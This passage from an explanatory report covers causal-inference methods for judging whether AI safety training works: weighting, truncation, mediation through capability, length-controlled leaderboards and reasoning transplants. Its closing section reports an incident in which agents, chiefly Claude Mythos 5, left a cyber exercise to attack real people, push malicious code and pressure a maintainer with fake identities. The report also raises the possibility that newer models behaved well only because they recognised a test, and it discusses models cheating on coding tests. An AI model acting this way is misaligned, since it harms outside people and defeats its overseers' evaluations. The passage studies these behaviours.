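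The loss compounds over successive decisions. With k rounds of safety training and ordinary weights, the effective sample size is 4,000 × [4p(1 − p)]ᵏ. After five rounds, it falls from 4,000 to about 430 if p is 80%, and to about 1 if p is 95%.

The formula can miss the failure in the last row of the table. If the developer always followed the score, software that estimates the probabilities from the data will give every run a 100% chance of the choice it got. Every weight is then 1, and the formula gives a perfect 4,000, even though the analysis is comparing high-scoring models that had the training with low-scoring models that didn't. Stabilised weights reveal the problem, because they average 0.5 here when they should average 1. In *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, Marta Spreafico recommends checking that average separately at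 each decision.

### Capping the weights

When a few weights are enormous, analysts usually cap them, which statisticians call truncation. Cole and Hernán (2008), in *Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, suggested truncation to make estimates more precise while accepting some bias. Many analysts now replace weights below the 1st percentile or above the 99th with the values at those percentiles.

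The 4,000 runs show what the cap costs. The second intervention really removes 10 points of misbehaviour. If the developer follows the score 95% of the time, expected results under different caps are:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (no cap) | −10.0 points | 760 |
| 10 | −12.7 points | 1,487 |
| 5 | −14.8 points | 2,714 |
| All weights equal | −17.2 points | 4,000 |

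Each reduction in the cap moves the estimate closer to the raw, confounded comparison. Whether capping is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. If runs vary by about 10 points, the uncapped estimate from 4,000 runs has a standard error of 0.7 points, and a cap of 10 makes the estimate much worse by adding a bias of 2.7 points. With only 100 runs, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and the same cap would slightly reduce the typical error. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) explains that more data reduces the variance but not the bias from truncation.

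Spreafico measured the trade-off in simulated HIV patients, where she knew the true effect. About 90% of the patients started treatment automatically if their CD4 count was below 400, while the others might or might not start. She generated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients each and estimated the immediate effect of treatment on the log-odds of death, which was truly −1.5:

| Weights | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
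| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not truncated | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Truncated at 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Truncated at 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Mild truncation helped, but more aggressive truncation gave the most consistent and least accurate estimates. It made a treatment that cut the odds of death by 78% appear to cut them by 24%. When exceptions were common, truncation did more harm than good, so she recommends reporting results for several cut-offs.

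She also found that errors persisted in samples of 1,000, and attributes this to the lack of exceptions. Some of the error may instead come from her weight model, a logistic regression in which the chance of treatment changes smoothly with the count, whereas the actual chance jumped at a count of 400. An analyst studying a release rule with a threshold could make the same mistake, and should include the threshold in the weight model.

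An alternative to capping is to estimate the effect for a different mix of runs. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference from observational data* (2026) describes overlap weights, which weight each treated unit by its probability of being untreated and each untreated unit by its probability of being treated. Suppose a developer adds safety training to 99% of 2,000 high-scoring runs and half of 2,000 low-scoring ones. Ordinary weights give an effective sample size of 305, and overlap weights give 2,079. But low-scoring runs make up 96% of the overlap-weighted sample, so the estimate mostly describes the effect on them. It may be of no use to a developer that is mainly worried about its most capable models.

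### Estimators that rely less on the weights

The g-formula avoids dividing by small probabilities. *Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments* (Martin, Santacatterina and Díaz, 2024) describes a version that works backwards from the last intervention. The analyst first fits a regression of behaviour on everything that came before it, then uses the regression to predict each run's behaviour with the last intervention set to its planned value. The analyst then regresses those predictions on the history before that intervention, and repeats both steps for each earlier intervention back to the first. The average of the final predictions estimates the behaviour rate under the plan.

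This is usually more precise than weighting, but every regression has to be right. Martin and colleagues think it is practically impossible to choose the correct formulas in advance. Where exceptions are rare, the regressions also extrapolate, and the analyst has no large weights to look for as a sign of it.

Doubly robust estimators combine a regression model with a weighting model. For a single decision, the best-known one takes the regression's prediction and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors. If the regression is right, those errors average zero even under wrong weights, so the correction adds no bias. The correction also removes the regression's bias if the weights are right. Zhang and colleagues found that doubly robust methods protected better against wrong models than regression or weighting alone, particularly a version that uses weights to fit the regression.

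The protection has a limit, because when both models are wrong their errors multiply. Take a group of versions of which 10% really get the intervention. Suppose the weight model puts the probability at 2%, and the regression underestimates treated versions' misbehaviour by 4 points. The regression alone is then off by 4 points for that group. The doubly robust estimate is off by

(0.10 − 0.02) × 4 / 0.02 = 16 points

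in the other direction. The small probability in the denominator does the damage, as it does in ordinary weighting. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for a binary treatment* reports that the estimator in its title copes better when exceptions are rare. That method also starts from a regression, then uses the probabilities to adjust the regression's predictions, according to *Causal evidence in health decision making*.

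For a sequence of decisions, Martin and colleagues developed an estimator that needs only one of the two models to be right at each decision. To allow for a wrong marginal structural model, they estimate the line that best approximates the true averages, whether or not those averages lie on a line. The analyst has to choose how much each training plan counts in the approximation, and the line depends on that choice.

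*Residual Balancing* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2019) describes a way to find weights without modeling the developer's decisions. The analyst predicts each intermediate score from the earlier history and keeps the residual, the part of the score that the history didn't predict. A computer then searches for weights, as even as possible, that make the residuals uncorrelated with later interventions and with the earlier history. The first intervention's effect on the score is in the predicted part, so the weighting preserves it.

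In simulations of 1,000 units and three decisions, ordinary weighting was biased when confounding was strong, even with a correct weight model. Residual balancing was roughly unbiased and more precise, and it did best in nearly all the scenarios with distorted measurements. The inventors of residual balancing ran these simulations, and their analysis of real data showed a less clear difference between the methods. Using data on 114 Democratic candidates in American elections, they estimated how an extra week of negative advertising affected the vote share of candidates who weren't incumbents. Weighting gave +1.42 points and residual balancing +0.98, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.54, so the two estimates are compatible.

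Residual balancing can still miss confounding that depends on a combination of measurements. If a developer reacts only when capability *and* deception scores are both high, balancing each score separately isn't enough.

All of these methods assume positivity and no hidden confounding. If the developer always bases the intervention on a simple high-or-low score, no positive weights can satisfy the residual-balancing conditions, so with that method the failure is at least detectable.

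### Six versions

The guarantees for these estimators are for large samples, but an analyst may have only six versions. If three had the intervention and three didn't, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, the same as with three training runs per arm.

That figure assumes that all 20 ways to choose the treated versions were equally likely, which isn't true if the developer was responding to scores. Suppose three of the six versions had high scores, and the developer treated each high-scoring version with 80% probability and each low-scoring version with 20% probability. Given that three versions were treated, there was a 63% chance that they would be the three high-scoring ones. If they were, a permutation test that accounts for those probabilities can't give a p-value below 0.63, however well the treated versions behave. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the training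 from the effect of whatever raised the scores.

With so few versions, the weights are also nearly impossible to estimate. A logistic regression can easily predict all six decisions perfectly, which gives estimated probabilities of 0 and 1 even if the developer would sometimes have chosen differently.

### Versions that share a base model

Counting versions can exaggerate how much data there is. Several releases often start from the same base model and inherit its quirks. Suppose m versions come from each base model, and ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from differences between base models. If every version of a base model gets the same treatment, the variance of the estimated effect is

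1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent versions. Take 12 versions from four base models, with ρ at one half, in line with Chang and colleagues' rough estimate for pretraining data in small models. The variance doubles, so the 12 versions are worth six. The permutation test suffers more. If two of the four base models got the intervention, there are only six ways to choose them, and the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/6. With six treated versions out of 12 independent ones it would have been 1/924.

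Shared lineage can also help, as it does with forking, if the developer trains versions of each base model both with and without the intervention.

A more serious problem arises if a version inherits the intervention itself. When a developer trains a new model from an older model's weights, or on its answers, the older model's safety training may still affect the new one. An analyst who counts the new model as untreated will tend to underestimate the effect. It is better to treat the whole chain of models as one unit with a history of interventions, even though this leaves fewer units to compare.

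### Causes that nobody recorded

In 2017 VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value, a simple measure of how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain away a result. If the misbehaviour rate falls from 30% to 20%, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and

E = 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37

A hidden cause could explain the whole fall in misbehaviour if its risk ratios with the intervention and with misbehaviour were both at least 2.37, after adjustment for everything measured. If one were lower, the other would have to be higher, for example 1.7 and 5.

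Data quality in the 4,000 runs would be too weak a confounder to meet the E-value of 2.37. Good data was 1.6 times as common with the second intervention as without it, and misbehaviour was two to three times as common with poor data. But staff who test a model by hand and add safety training because it lies to them could easily create a link stronger than 2.37. The E-value is the strength of confounding needed to explain away the estimate, and someone who knows how the company makes decisions has to judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. An analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With six versions, the interval will often include no effect, and the E-value is then 1 because the result is consistent with no effect even without confounding.

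The political scientist Matthew Blackwell proposed a more flexible approach in 2014, building on earlier work by Robins and others. Its confounding function states how much the treated and untreated groups would differ if both had received the same treatment. In the simplest case the difference is a constant, d, the extra misbehaviour to expect from the treated versions whether or not they got the training. The corrected effect is then

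observed difference − d

If the observed change is −10 points, the effect is −14 if d is 4, −6 if d is −4, and zero if d is −10. The sign of d depends on how the company works. If staff add safety training to models that worry them, d is positive and the raw estimate understates the benefit. If a careful team both adds safety training and cleans the data, d is negative and the raw estimate overstates the benefit. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst needs an assumption about d at each stage.

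Blackwell and Yamauchi (2021) point out in *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* that researchers rarely know how severe the confounding is. They offer a way to remove confounding that stays constant over time. In their example, a candidate whose opponent has cast unpopular votes may run more negative advertisements and also be more likely to win. Similarly, a cautious AI developer may use more safety training and also have habits that reduce misbehaviour in other ways.

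One solution is to give each developer its own term in the weight model, called a fixed effect. In the simplest version, a developer that used an intervention in 16 of 20 releases has an estimated 80% probability of using it in any release, whatever the reason for its caution. Weighting by that probability removes confounding from every stable trait, measured or not, but not from traits that change, such as the size of the safety team.

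The method needs long histories. Blackwell and Yamauchi prove that it works as the numbers of units and periods grow together. A developer with an 80% chance of using the intervention in each release has about a one-in-three chance of using it in all of its first five, and the data then can't determine that developer's fixed effect. Blackwell and Yamauchi suggest either dropping such units or assigning them a probability close to 0 or 1. With a handful of AI companies and a few comparable releases from each, dropping them might leave nothing to analyse.

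### Noisy capability scores

Errors in a capability benchmark bias the weighted estimate when the developer decided whether to apply the intervention based on how capable the model seemed to staff in daily use, but the analyst has only the benchmark score. If the developer based the decision on the score itself, those errors don't cause bias.

Suppose half of a developer's versions are truly strong. Staff can tell, and they give safety training to 80% of the strong versions and 20% of the weak ones. Strong versions misbehave 20 points more often than weak ones, and the training removes 10 points from both. The analyst adjusts for a benchmark that classifies each version as strong or weak and is sometimes wrong, independently of the training:

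| Adjustment | Estimated effect of safety training |
| --- | --- |
| None | +2.0 points |
| Benchmark that is right 80% of the time | −1.2 points |
| Benchmark that is right 95% of the time | −6.8 points |
| True capability | −10.0 points |

A benchmark that is 80% accurate removes about a quarter of the confounding. Even at 95% accuracy, the estimate misses almost a third of the effect. Weighting by the benchmark gives the same answers as adjusting for it. Adding more versions would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error. Combining several benchmarks helps if their errors are unrelated. Adding questions to one benchmark reduces chance error, but doesn't help if the benchmark tests the wrong skills.

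Contamination is harder to correct. If benchmark questions leak into the training data, a model can score well using memorised answers, and the size of the error then depends on how the developer trained the model. Suppose releases with safety training also used newer data containing leaked questions, which raised their scores by 5 points. At equal scores, those models are 5 points less capable than the others. If each point of capability adds 0.4 points of misbehaviour, the comparison overstates the reduction from safety training by 2 points.

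A developer can reduce this error by writing new questions, keeping them private and running them on saved checkpoints of every version. But if a contaminated score influenced the decision, the new scores can't replace it.

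## How can an effect be estimated with capability held fixed?

Suppose safety training halves how often a coding model cheats to pass tests. The training may have made the model less inclined to cheat, or just worse at finding ways to do it. A developer deciding whether to release this version needs only the total effect, which is the same in both cases. But a developer who plans to use the same training on a much more capable model also needs to know the cause, because an improvement that came from lost skill would probably disappear.

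*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which can cause clots too. The pill's total effect on clots varies between populations because it depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. The part of the effect that doesn't involve pregnancy should vary less.

Even a good trial of the safety training isn't enough to estimate such an effect. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that researchers who randomise only the exposure can't separate its direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every person gets both treatments in turn. The nearest equivalent for AI is to train every seed both with and without the intervention. Researchers would then see how each run behaves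 with the capability it ends up with, but not how a safety-trained model would behave with the capability it would have had without the training.

### What "held fixed" can mean

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), notions of a direct effect differ in what it means for the intermediate variable to remain unchanged. Let Y(a, c) be the behaviour rate that would result if the developer set the safety intervention to a and capability to c. The controlled direct effect sets capability to the same value in both arms:

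E[Y(1, c) − Y(0, c)]

The natural direct effect instead gives each run the capability it would have had without the intervention, C(0):

E[Y(1, C(0)) − Y(0, C(0))]

The rest of the total effect is the natural indirect effect, which leaves the intervention in place and changes capability from C(0) to C(1):

E[Y(1, C(1)) − Y(1, C(0))]

Interventional effects replace a run's own capability with a random draw from a whole arm. If G(a) is a draw from the capabilities of runs with intervention a, the interventional direct and indirect effects are

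E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))] and E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]

In an invented example, 50% of runs without the intervention and 70% of runs with it turn out highly capable, and nothing else influences both capability and behaviour. The misbehaviour rates are:

| | Without intervention | With intervention | Controlled direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low capability | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| High capability | 30% | 12% | −18 points |

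The controlled direct effect differs by capability level, and a developer planning a stronger model should use the effect at high capability, −18 points. The natural direct effect is −10 points, the average of the two controlled direct effects over the 50–50 mix of capability levels found without the intervention. The natural indirect effect is +0.8 points, because the intervention raises the share of highly capable runs by 20 percentage points, and high capability adds 4 points of misbehaviour when the intervention is present. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of −9.2 points. The interventional effects are the same as the natural ones here.

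Pearl defines the indirect effect with the intervention absent. With this definition, high capability adds 20 points and the indirect effect is +4, so the direct and indirect effects add up to −6, which isn't the total effect. Both definitions are legitimate, but anyone reporting the share of an effect that runs through capability needs to state which one they used.

*Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* notes that a controlled indirect effect has no general definition. Pearl's explanation is that holding variables constant can block the route through capability but not the direct route.

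### What each definition assumes

For the controlled direct effect, capability takes the place of the second decision in a marginal structural model. *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) lists the assumptions as consistency, positivity and sequential ignorability. The last of these has two parts:

- nothing unmeasured confounds the effect of the intervention on behaviour
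- nothing unmeasured confounds the effect of capability on behaviour, given the intervention and everything measured before capability

Assigning the intervention at random prevents confounding of its own effect, but data quality that nobody measured can still confound the effect of capability.

Natural effects need the stronger condition that Y(1, c) is independent of C(0), given variables that the intervention doesn't affect. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it links a model's behaviour with the intervention to its capability without it. It generally fails when the intervention changes another variable that affects both capability and behaviour. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that measuring this variable doesn't solve the problem, because the data are still compatible with more than one natural effect unless the analyst assumes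 a particular form for the equations relating the variables.

*Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains that interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption. But their direct and indirect parts add up to the "overall effect", which can differ from the total effect because drawing a run's capability at random breaks the link between that capability and the run's other traits.

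They also don't remove unmeasured confounding. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?* uses interventional effects to study medical costs in Korea, with survey data that don't include illness severity. It says the advantage over natural effects in that setting is "one of definition rather than of identification". An analyst with no record of data quality would have the same problem.

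### When training changes reasoning length too

Zhou and Wodtke give a political example of the hard case. People may be less willing to attack a fellow democracy because they think it would be immoral. But learning that a country is a democracy may also make people see it as less threatening, and the perceived threat affects both their moral judgement and their support for war.

For AI, suppose safety training makes a model reason at greater length before answering. Longer reasoning makes the model more capable and also, by a separate route, makes it misbehave more, perhaps because it considers more ways to cheat. Let L be reasoning length, C capability and Y misbehaviour in percentage points:

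L = A + e₁

C = L + e₂

Y = −4A + 2C + 3L + e₃

The error terms are independent and have equal variance, and the developer assigned A at random. Safety training lengthens reasoning by one unit, which raises capability by one unit, so its total effect is −4 + 2 + 3 = +1. Holding capability fixed removes only the 2, because reasoning still gets longer. The controlled direct effect is therefore −4 + 3 = −1. The training would reduce misbehaviour at equal capability, but the capability it adds increases misbehaviour by a larger amount.

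An ordinary regression doesn't find the −1:

| Method | Estimated effect of safety training |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on A only | +1 |
| Regression on A and C | −2.5 |
| Regression on A, C and L | −4 |
| Sequential g-estimation | −1 |

Leaving reasoning length out of the regression gives an estimate of −2.5 because models with equal capability differ in other ways, as in the earlier example with data quality. At equal capability, a trained model's reasoning is on average only half a unit longer than an untrained model's, instead of a full unit, so the estimate includes 1.5 points of harm instead of 3.

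Adding reasoning length to the regression estimates a different effect, the one with both capability and reasoning length held fixed. This estimate is −4 because it excludes all the harm from longer reasoning.

Sequential g-estimation uses two regressions. The analyst first regresses misbehaviour on A, L and C, but keeps only the coefficient on capability, which is correctly 2. The analyst then subtracts capability's contribution from each run's misbehaviour:

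Y − 2C = −4A + 3L + e₃

Finally, the analyst regresses this adjusted outcome on A alone. This regression lets reasoning length change with the training, so the coefficient is −4 + 3 = −1.

Vansteelandt proposed using g-estimation for controlled direct effects in 2009, because standard regression can't handle a confounder that the exposure affects. The two-step version here also assumes that a unit of capability adds the same amount of misbehaviour whatever the reasoning length. If it adds more when models reason at length, the analyst has to include that interaction and subtract a different amount for each run. The standard errors from the second regression are also unreliable, because the software treats the subtracted amount as known. The analyst can correct them by repeating both steps on resampled runs.

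Sequential g-estimation can't remove the bias in the earlier example, where nobody measured data quality. The first regression would misestimate the effect of capability, so the analyst would subtract the wrong amount and again get −1 instead of the true direct effect of −4.

### Weighting on capability

Inverse probability weighting can estimate the same effect. In a randomised trial, each run gets the stabilised weight

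P(C | A) / P(C | A, L)

The denominator removes the influence of reasoning length on capability within each arm. *Social contact and inequalities in depressive symptoms and loneliness among older adults*, which holds social contact fixed while studying the effects of education and wealth, explains what the numerator does. Because the numerator is conditional on the exposure, the weights balance the intermediate confounder only within each exposure group and keep the differences that the exposure caused.

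A simpler invented example shows the weights at work. Of 1,000 runs without safety training, 25% reason at length, and of 1,000 runs with it, 75% do. High capability results in 80% of the runs with long reasoning and 20% of those with short reasoning. Misbehaviour is 20% for an untrained model with short reasoning and low capability. Safety training subtracts 10 points, high capability adds 10, and long reasoning adds 12:

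| Safety training | Reasoning | Capability | Runs | Misbehaviour | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Short | Low | 600 | 20% | 0.81 |
| No | Short | High | 150 | 30% | 1.75 |
| No | Long | Low | 50 | 32% | 3.25 |
| No | Long | High | 200 | 42% | 0.44 |
| Yes | Short | Low | 200 | 10% | 0.44 |
| Yes | Short | High | 50 | 20% | 3.25 |
| Yes | Long | Low | 150 | 22% | 1.75 |
| Yes | Long | High | 600 | 32% | 0.81 |

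The total effect is −1 point, from 26.5% to 25.5%. Comparing only highly capable runs gives 36.9% without the training and 31.1% with it, a difference of −5.8 points. After weighting, the rates are 33% and 29%, which gives the correct controlled direct effect of −4 points. Comparing only low-capability runs gives the same differences, −5.8 points before weighting and −4 after.

Before weighting, 25% of all runs without safety training had long reasoning, but 57% of the highly capable ones did. Weighting returns the share among highly capable runs to that of the whole arm, which is 25% without safety training and 75% with it. This reduces the effective sample size from 2,000 to about 1,400.

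Weighting works much worse for a continuous capability score. In the linear example, it recovers −1 with unlimited data. But if the errors are normally distributed, the weights have infinite variance, so a few runs whose capability is very unusual for their reasoning length can dominate the estimate even in a large sample. For this reason, Loeys, Moerkerke and colleagues (2014), in *Estimation of Controlled Direct Effects*, recommend an approach without inverse probability weights. They used it to study whether anxious attachment during a relationship affects distress two years after a breakup in ways other than through rumination. Sequential g-estimation seems the better choice for benchmark scores, as long as the analyst can trust the regression.

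### Nobody can simply set capability

All of these calculations assume the developer could set capability to c, so Hernán and Robins's objection about gaining 20 kg applies here too. If raising a benchmark score to 70 adds 3 points of misbehaviour when done with more coding data but removes 1 point when done with longer pretraining, "set capability to 70" doesn't specify which change the estimate describes.

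Such an estimate is still acceptable under the less strict structural view, and it may be enough to explain a past result. It is less useful for a forecast, because a future model will gain its capability in some particular way. An analyst could specify one method of raising capability, such as adding coding data until the score reaches 70, and test on small models whether another method leads to the same behaviour. If it does, the ambiguity about method does not affect the estimate for that outcome.

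*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats a direct effect as the result of two interventions in sequence. The first sets the treatment, and the second draws the intermediate variable at random from some distribution. When that variable is capability, the developer would still need a way to give a model the capability that was drawn.

Principal stratification avoids setting capability at all. The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced it under that name in 2002. The analyst groups runs by the pair C(0) and C(1), and estimates the total effect among runs whose capability would be the same either way:

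E[Y(1) − Y(0) | C(0) = C(1)]

In runs where the intervention doesn't change capability, a change in capability can't explain its effect. In medicine, nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment, so the analyst has to make assumptions about which patients belong to the corresponding group. A developer can come closer to observing both outcomes by training each seed with and without the intervention, although Nadkarni and colleagues found that even exact reruns give different results.

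However, the answer applies only to the runs in the group, and the group may be empty. It is empty in the linear example, because safety training raises every run's capability by exactly one unit. A result for runs whose capability didn't change also may not apply to the rest.

### Splitting the recipe into parts

With separable effects, the question is about training instead of capability. Pearl describes a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for them, which changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches, that is, if the path from the drug to the headache were disabled. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin wouldn't answer this, since people also take aspirin for other reasons.

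Pearl uses natural effects and thinks it unnatural to add a variable to the graph for each path a manufacturer might disable. The separable approach adds such variables by dividing the treatment into components that someone could in principle give separately. This suits a training recipe well because the recipe's components are real files and settings.

Suppose the safety intervention in the linear example consists of worked examples with long reasoning that end in safe decisions. The developer could rewrite them with short reasoning, and could also write long reasoning for ordinary examples. If the length of the examples affects behaviour only through the model's reasoning length, and the decisions they teach don't affect reasoning length, the changes in misbehaviour are:

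| | Ordinary decisions | Safe decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short reasoning | 0 | −4 points |
| Long reasoning | +5 points | +1 point |

The original intervention, in the bottom right, raises misbehaviour by 1 point. Teaching the same safe decisions with short reasoning would lower it by 4 points. This estimate is more useful to the developer than the controlled direct effect of −1 because it identifies a dataset to train on next. However, the developer would give up the capability that long reasoning would have added.

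Medical researchers usually have data only on patients who got all of a treatment's components or none, so they need assumptions to predict the effects of other combinations. But a developer can train all four versions in a factorial experiment and check whether short safety examples leave reasoning length unchanged. If they don't, the table still shows each dataset's effect, but the differences no longer isolate the effect of reasoning length.

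### Comparing answers of equal length

Answer length is easier to set than capability, and the makers of chatbot leaderboards have tried for several years to hold length fixed. AlpacaEval is an automated test in which a language model acts as judge, comparing a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's win rate by making the model wordier.

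Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They treated length as an undesirable mediator and explicitly based their method on controlled direct effects. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, they predict the judge's preference with

logistic(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(d) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

where d is the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation. The θ terms measure each model's general quality, φ measures the effect of length, and the last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so going from long to very long makes little difference. After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

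The correction was tested by asking models to be either concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Claude 2.1's range narrowed much less, from 9.2%–24.4% to 18.2%–30.3%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out useful information.

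The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weak evidence that the method isolates quality, because the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07 and Arena's voters may also favour long answers.

From a causal point of view, the main gap is the one in the reasoning-length example. A more thorough model writes longer and better answers, but the regression has no measure of thoroughness. Its estimate of the effect of length may therefore include some of the benefit of thoroughness, making the correction too large, just as the regression without L estimated the effect of capability as 3.5 instead of 2.

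The method also extrapolates when few answers are close to equal in length. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The real win rate was 3.7%, but a version of the correction without safeguards raised it to 25.9%. The regression attributed the bad results to the short answers and predicted that longer ones would have done well. Penalising large values of φ lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the real rate.

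*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added a similar correction to Arena itself, covering answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, of which length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Li and colleagues call length a confounder, but it is a mediator, because the model determines how long its answers are. They acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that step-by-step explanations might make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

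Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* mentions it as part of the rating system, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists it as the default view in late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced terms for two more biases in a new set of votes, including a bias towards the answer on the left. If the site assigns positions at random, adjusting for an answer's position is much safer than adjusting for its length, because the model can't influence where its answer appears.

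Researchers can also set length directly by stating a limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) recommends this, partly because many questions have no obvious right length. It found that a small model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested in the prompt. A stated limit makes the intervention clear, but it also tests how well a model writes to a limit, and the model may answer most users differently.

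### Giving one checkpoint another's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is a mediator that researchers can copy exactly. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used this to compare checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The early checkpoint had finished supervised fine-tuning, and the final one had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

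Each checkpoint wrote out its reasoning for the same 100 addition problems. Dalton then inserted one checkpoint's reasoning into the other's context as though the second had written it, stopped just before the final answer, and let the receiving checkpoint finish. The share of correct answers was:

| Receiving checkpoint | Early checkpoint's reasoning | Final checkpoint's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
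| Early | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 91% | 95% |

Later training improved accuracy by 6 points, from 89% to 95%, when each checkpoint used its own reasoning. No ordinary training experiment provides the bottom-left cell, which shows the later model's accuracy with the earlier model's reasoning. This is Y(1, C(0)), with the reasoning text replacing capability as the mediator. The natural effects can therefore be calculated by subtraction, without a cross-world assumption. The direct effect is 91 − 89 = 2 points, and the indirect effect through the text is 95 − 91 = 4 points. Under Pearl's definition, the indirect effect is 96 − 89 = 7 points.

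The difference between 4 and 7 is an interaction of −3 points (95% interval −8 to 1), so there is no clear evidence that the two checkpoints respond differently to the source of the reasoning. The better text helped both. The comparison doesn't isolate one training change, because several stages and datasets separate them.

The final checkpoint's reasoning seems to have produced better results than the early checkpoint's mainly because it contained fewer mistakes to copy. When the checkpoints answered immediately, with no reasoning supplied, they got 99% and 98% right, which was better than any of the four combinations of checkpoint and supplied reasoning. The early checkpoint's reasoning had originally led to a correct answer on 90 problems and the final checkpoint's on 97, and whichever checkpoint received the reasoning had close to the same accuracy. On ten problems, the early checkpoint's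 reasoning led to a wrong answer although both checkpoints could answer correctly without it. Given that reasoning, the early checkpoint repeated the mistake on all ten problems and the final checkpoint on seven.

Dalton kept all 100 problems, whether or not the original answer was right. In a larger comparison of three checkpoints, the final checkpoint's reasoning also gave the best results. But that comparison used only the 77 problems on which all three checkpoints had produced complete, usable reasoning, and training can affect which problems those are.

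A developer could do the same with misbehaviour by giving a new version the reasoning that an old version wrote before cheating. If the new version cheats as often as the old one did, the safety training probably worked by changing what the model writes. If it refuses to continue, the training also changed how the model responds to the same reasoning. But the new version might never write anything like the inserted text, so its response may not reflect its normal behaviour.

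Capability can't be transplanted the way written reasoning can. Written reasoning is separate text that enters the model at a known point, but capability is spread through the same weights that produce the model's other behaviour, so copying those weights would copy that behaviour too.

Dalton's attempts to transplant something far smaller, the carry in an addition problem, show how difficult this is. Simple classifiers could partly detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a problem required carrying a 1 into a given column. Dalton then replaced parts of that activity with activity from another problem to try to make the model behave as if the carry had changed. One method produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for the early checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Another, tested on 64 pairs of problems, never produced it.

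## Did newer Claude models behave better because of training or because they noticed the test?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The Institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 count. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake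 identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer caught the code, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic and the Institute each published an investigation in October, and both found that newer Claude models attacked far less often in reconstructions of the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which aims to keep a model within the limits set for it, may have contributed to the improvement. The Institute, however, says it can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test.

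### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 many times from a point in the record of its original run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every model got the same history, so differences in how the runs began can't explain the gap. But Mythos 5 had produced that history, while the other models were continuing a plan they might never have made. The replays can't show how often those models would have reached the same point on their own.

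XenoSpectrum adds that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that Mythos 5 almost never stopped once it had begun one.

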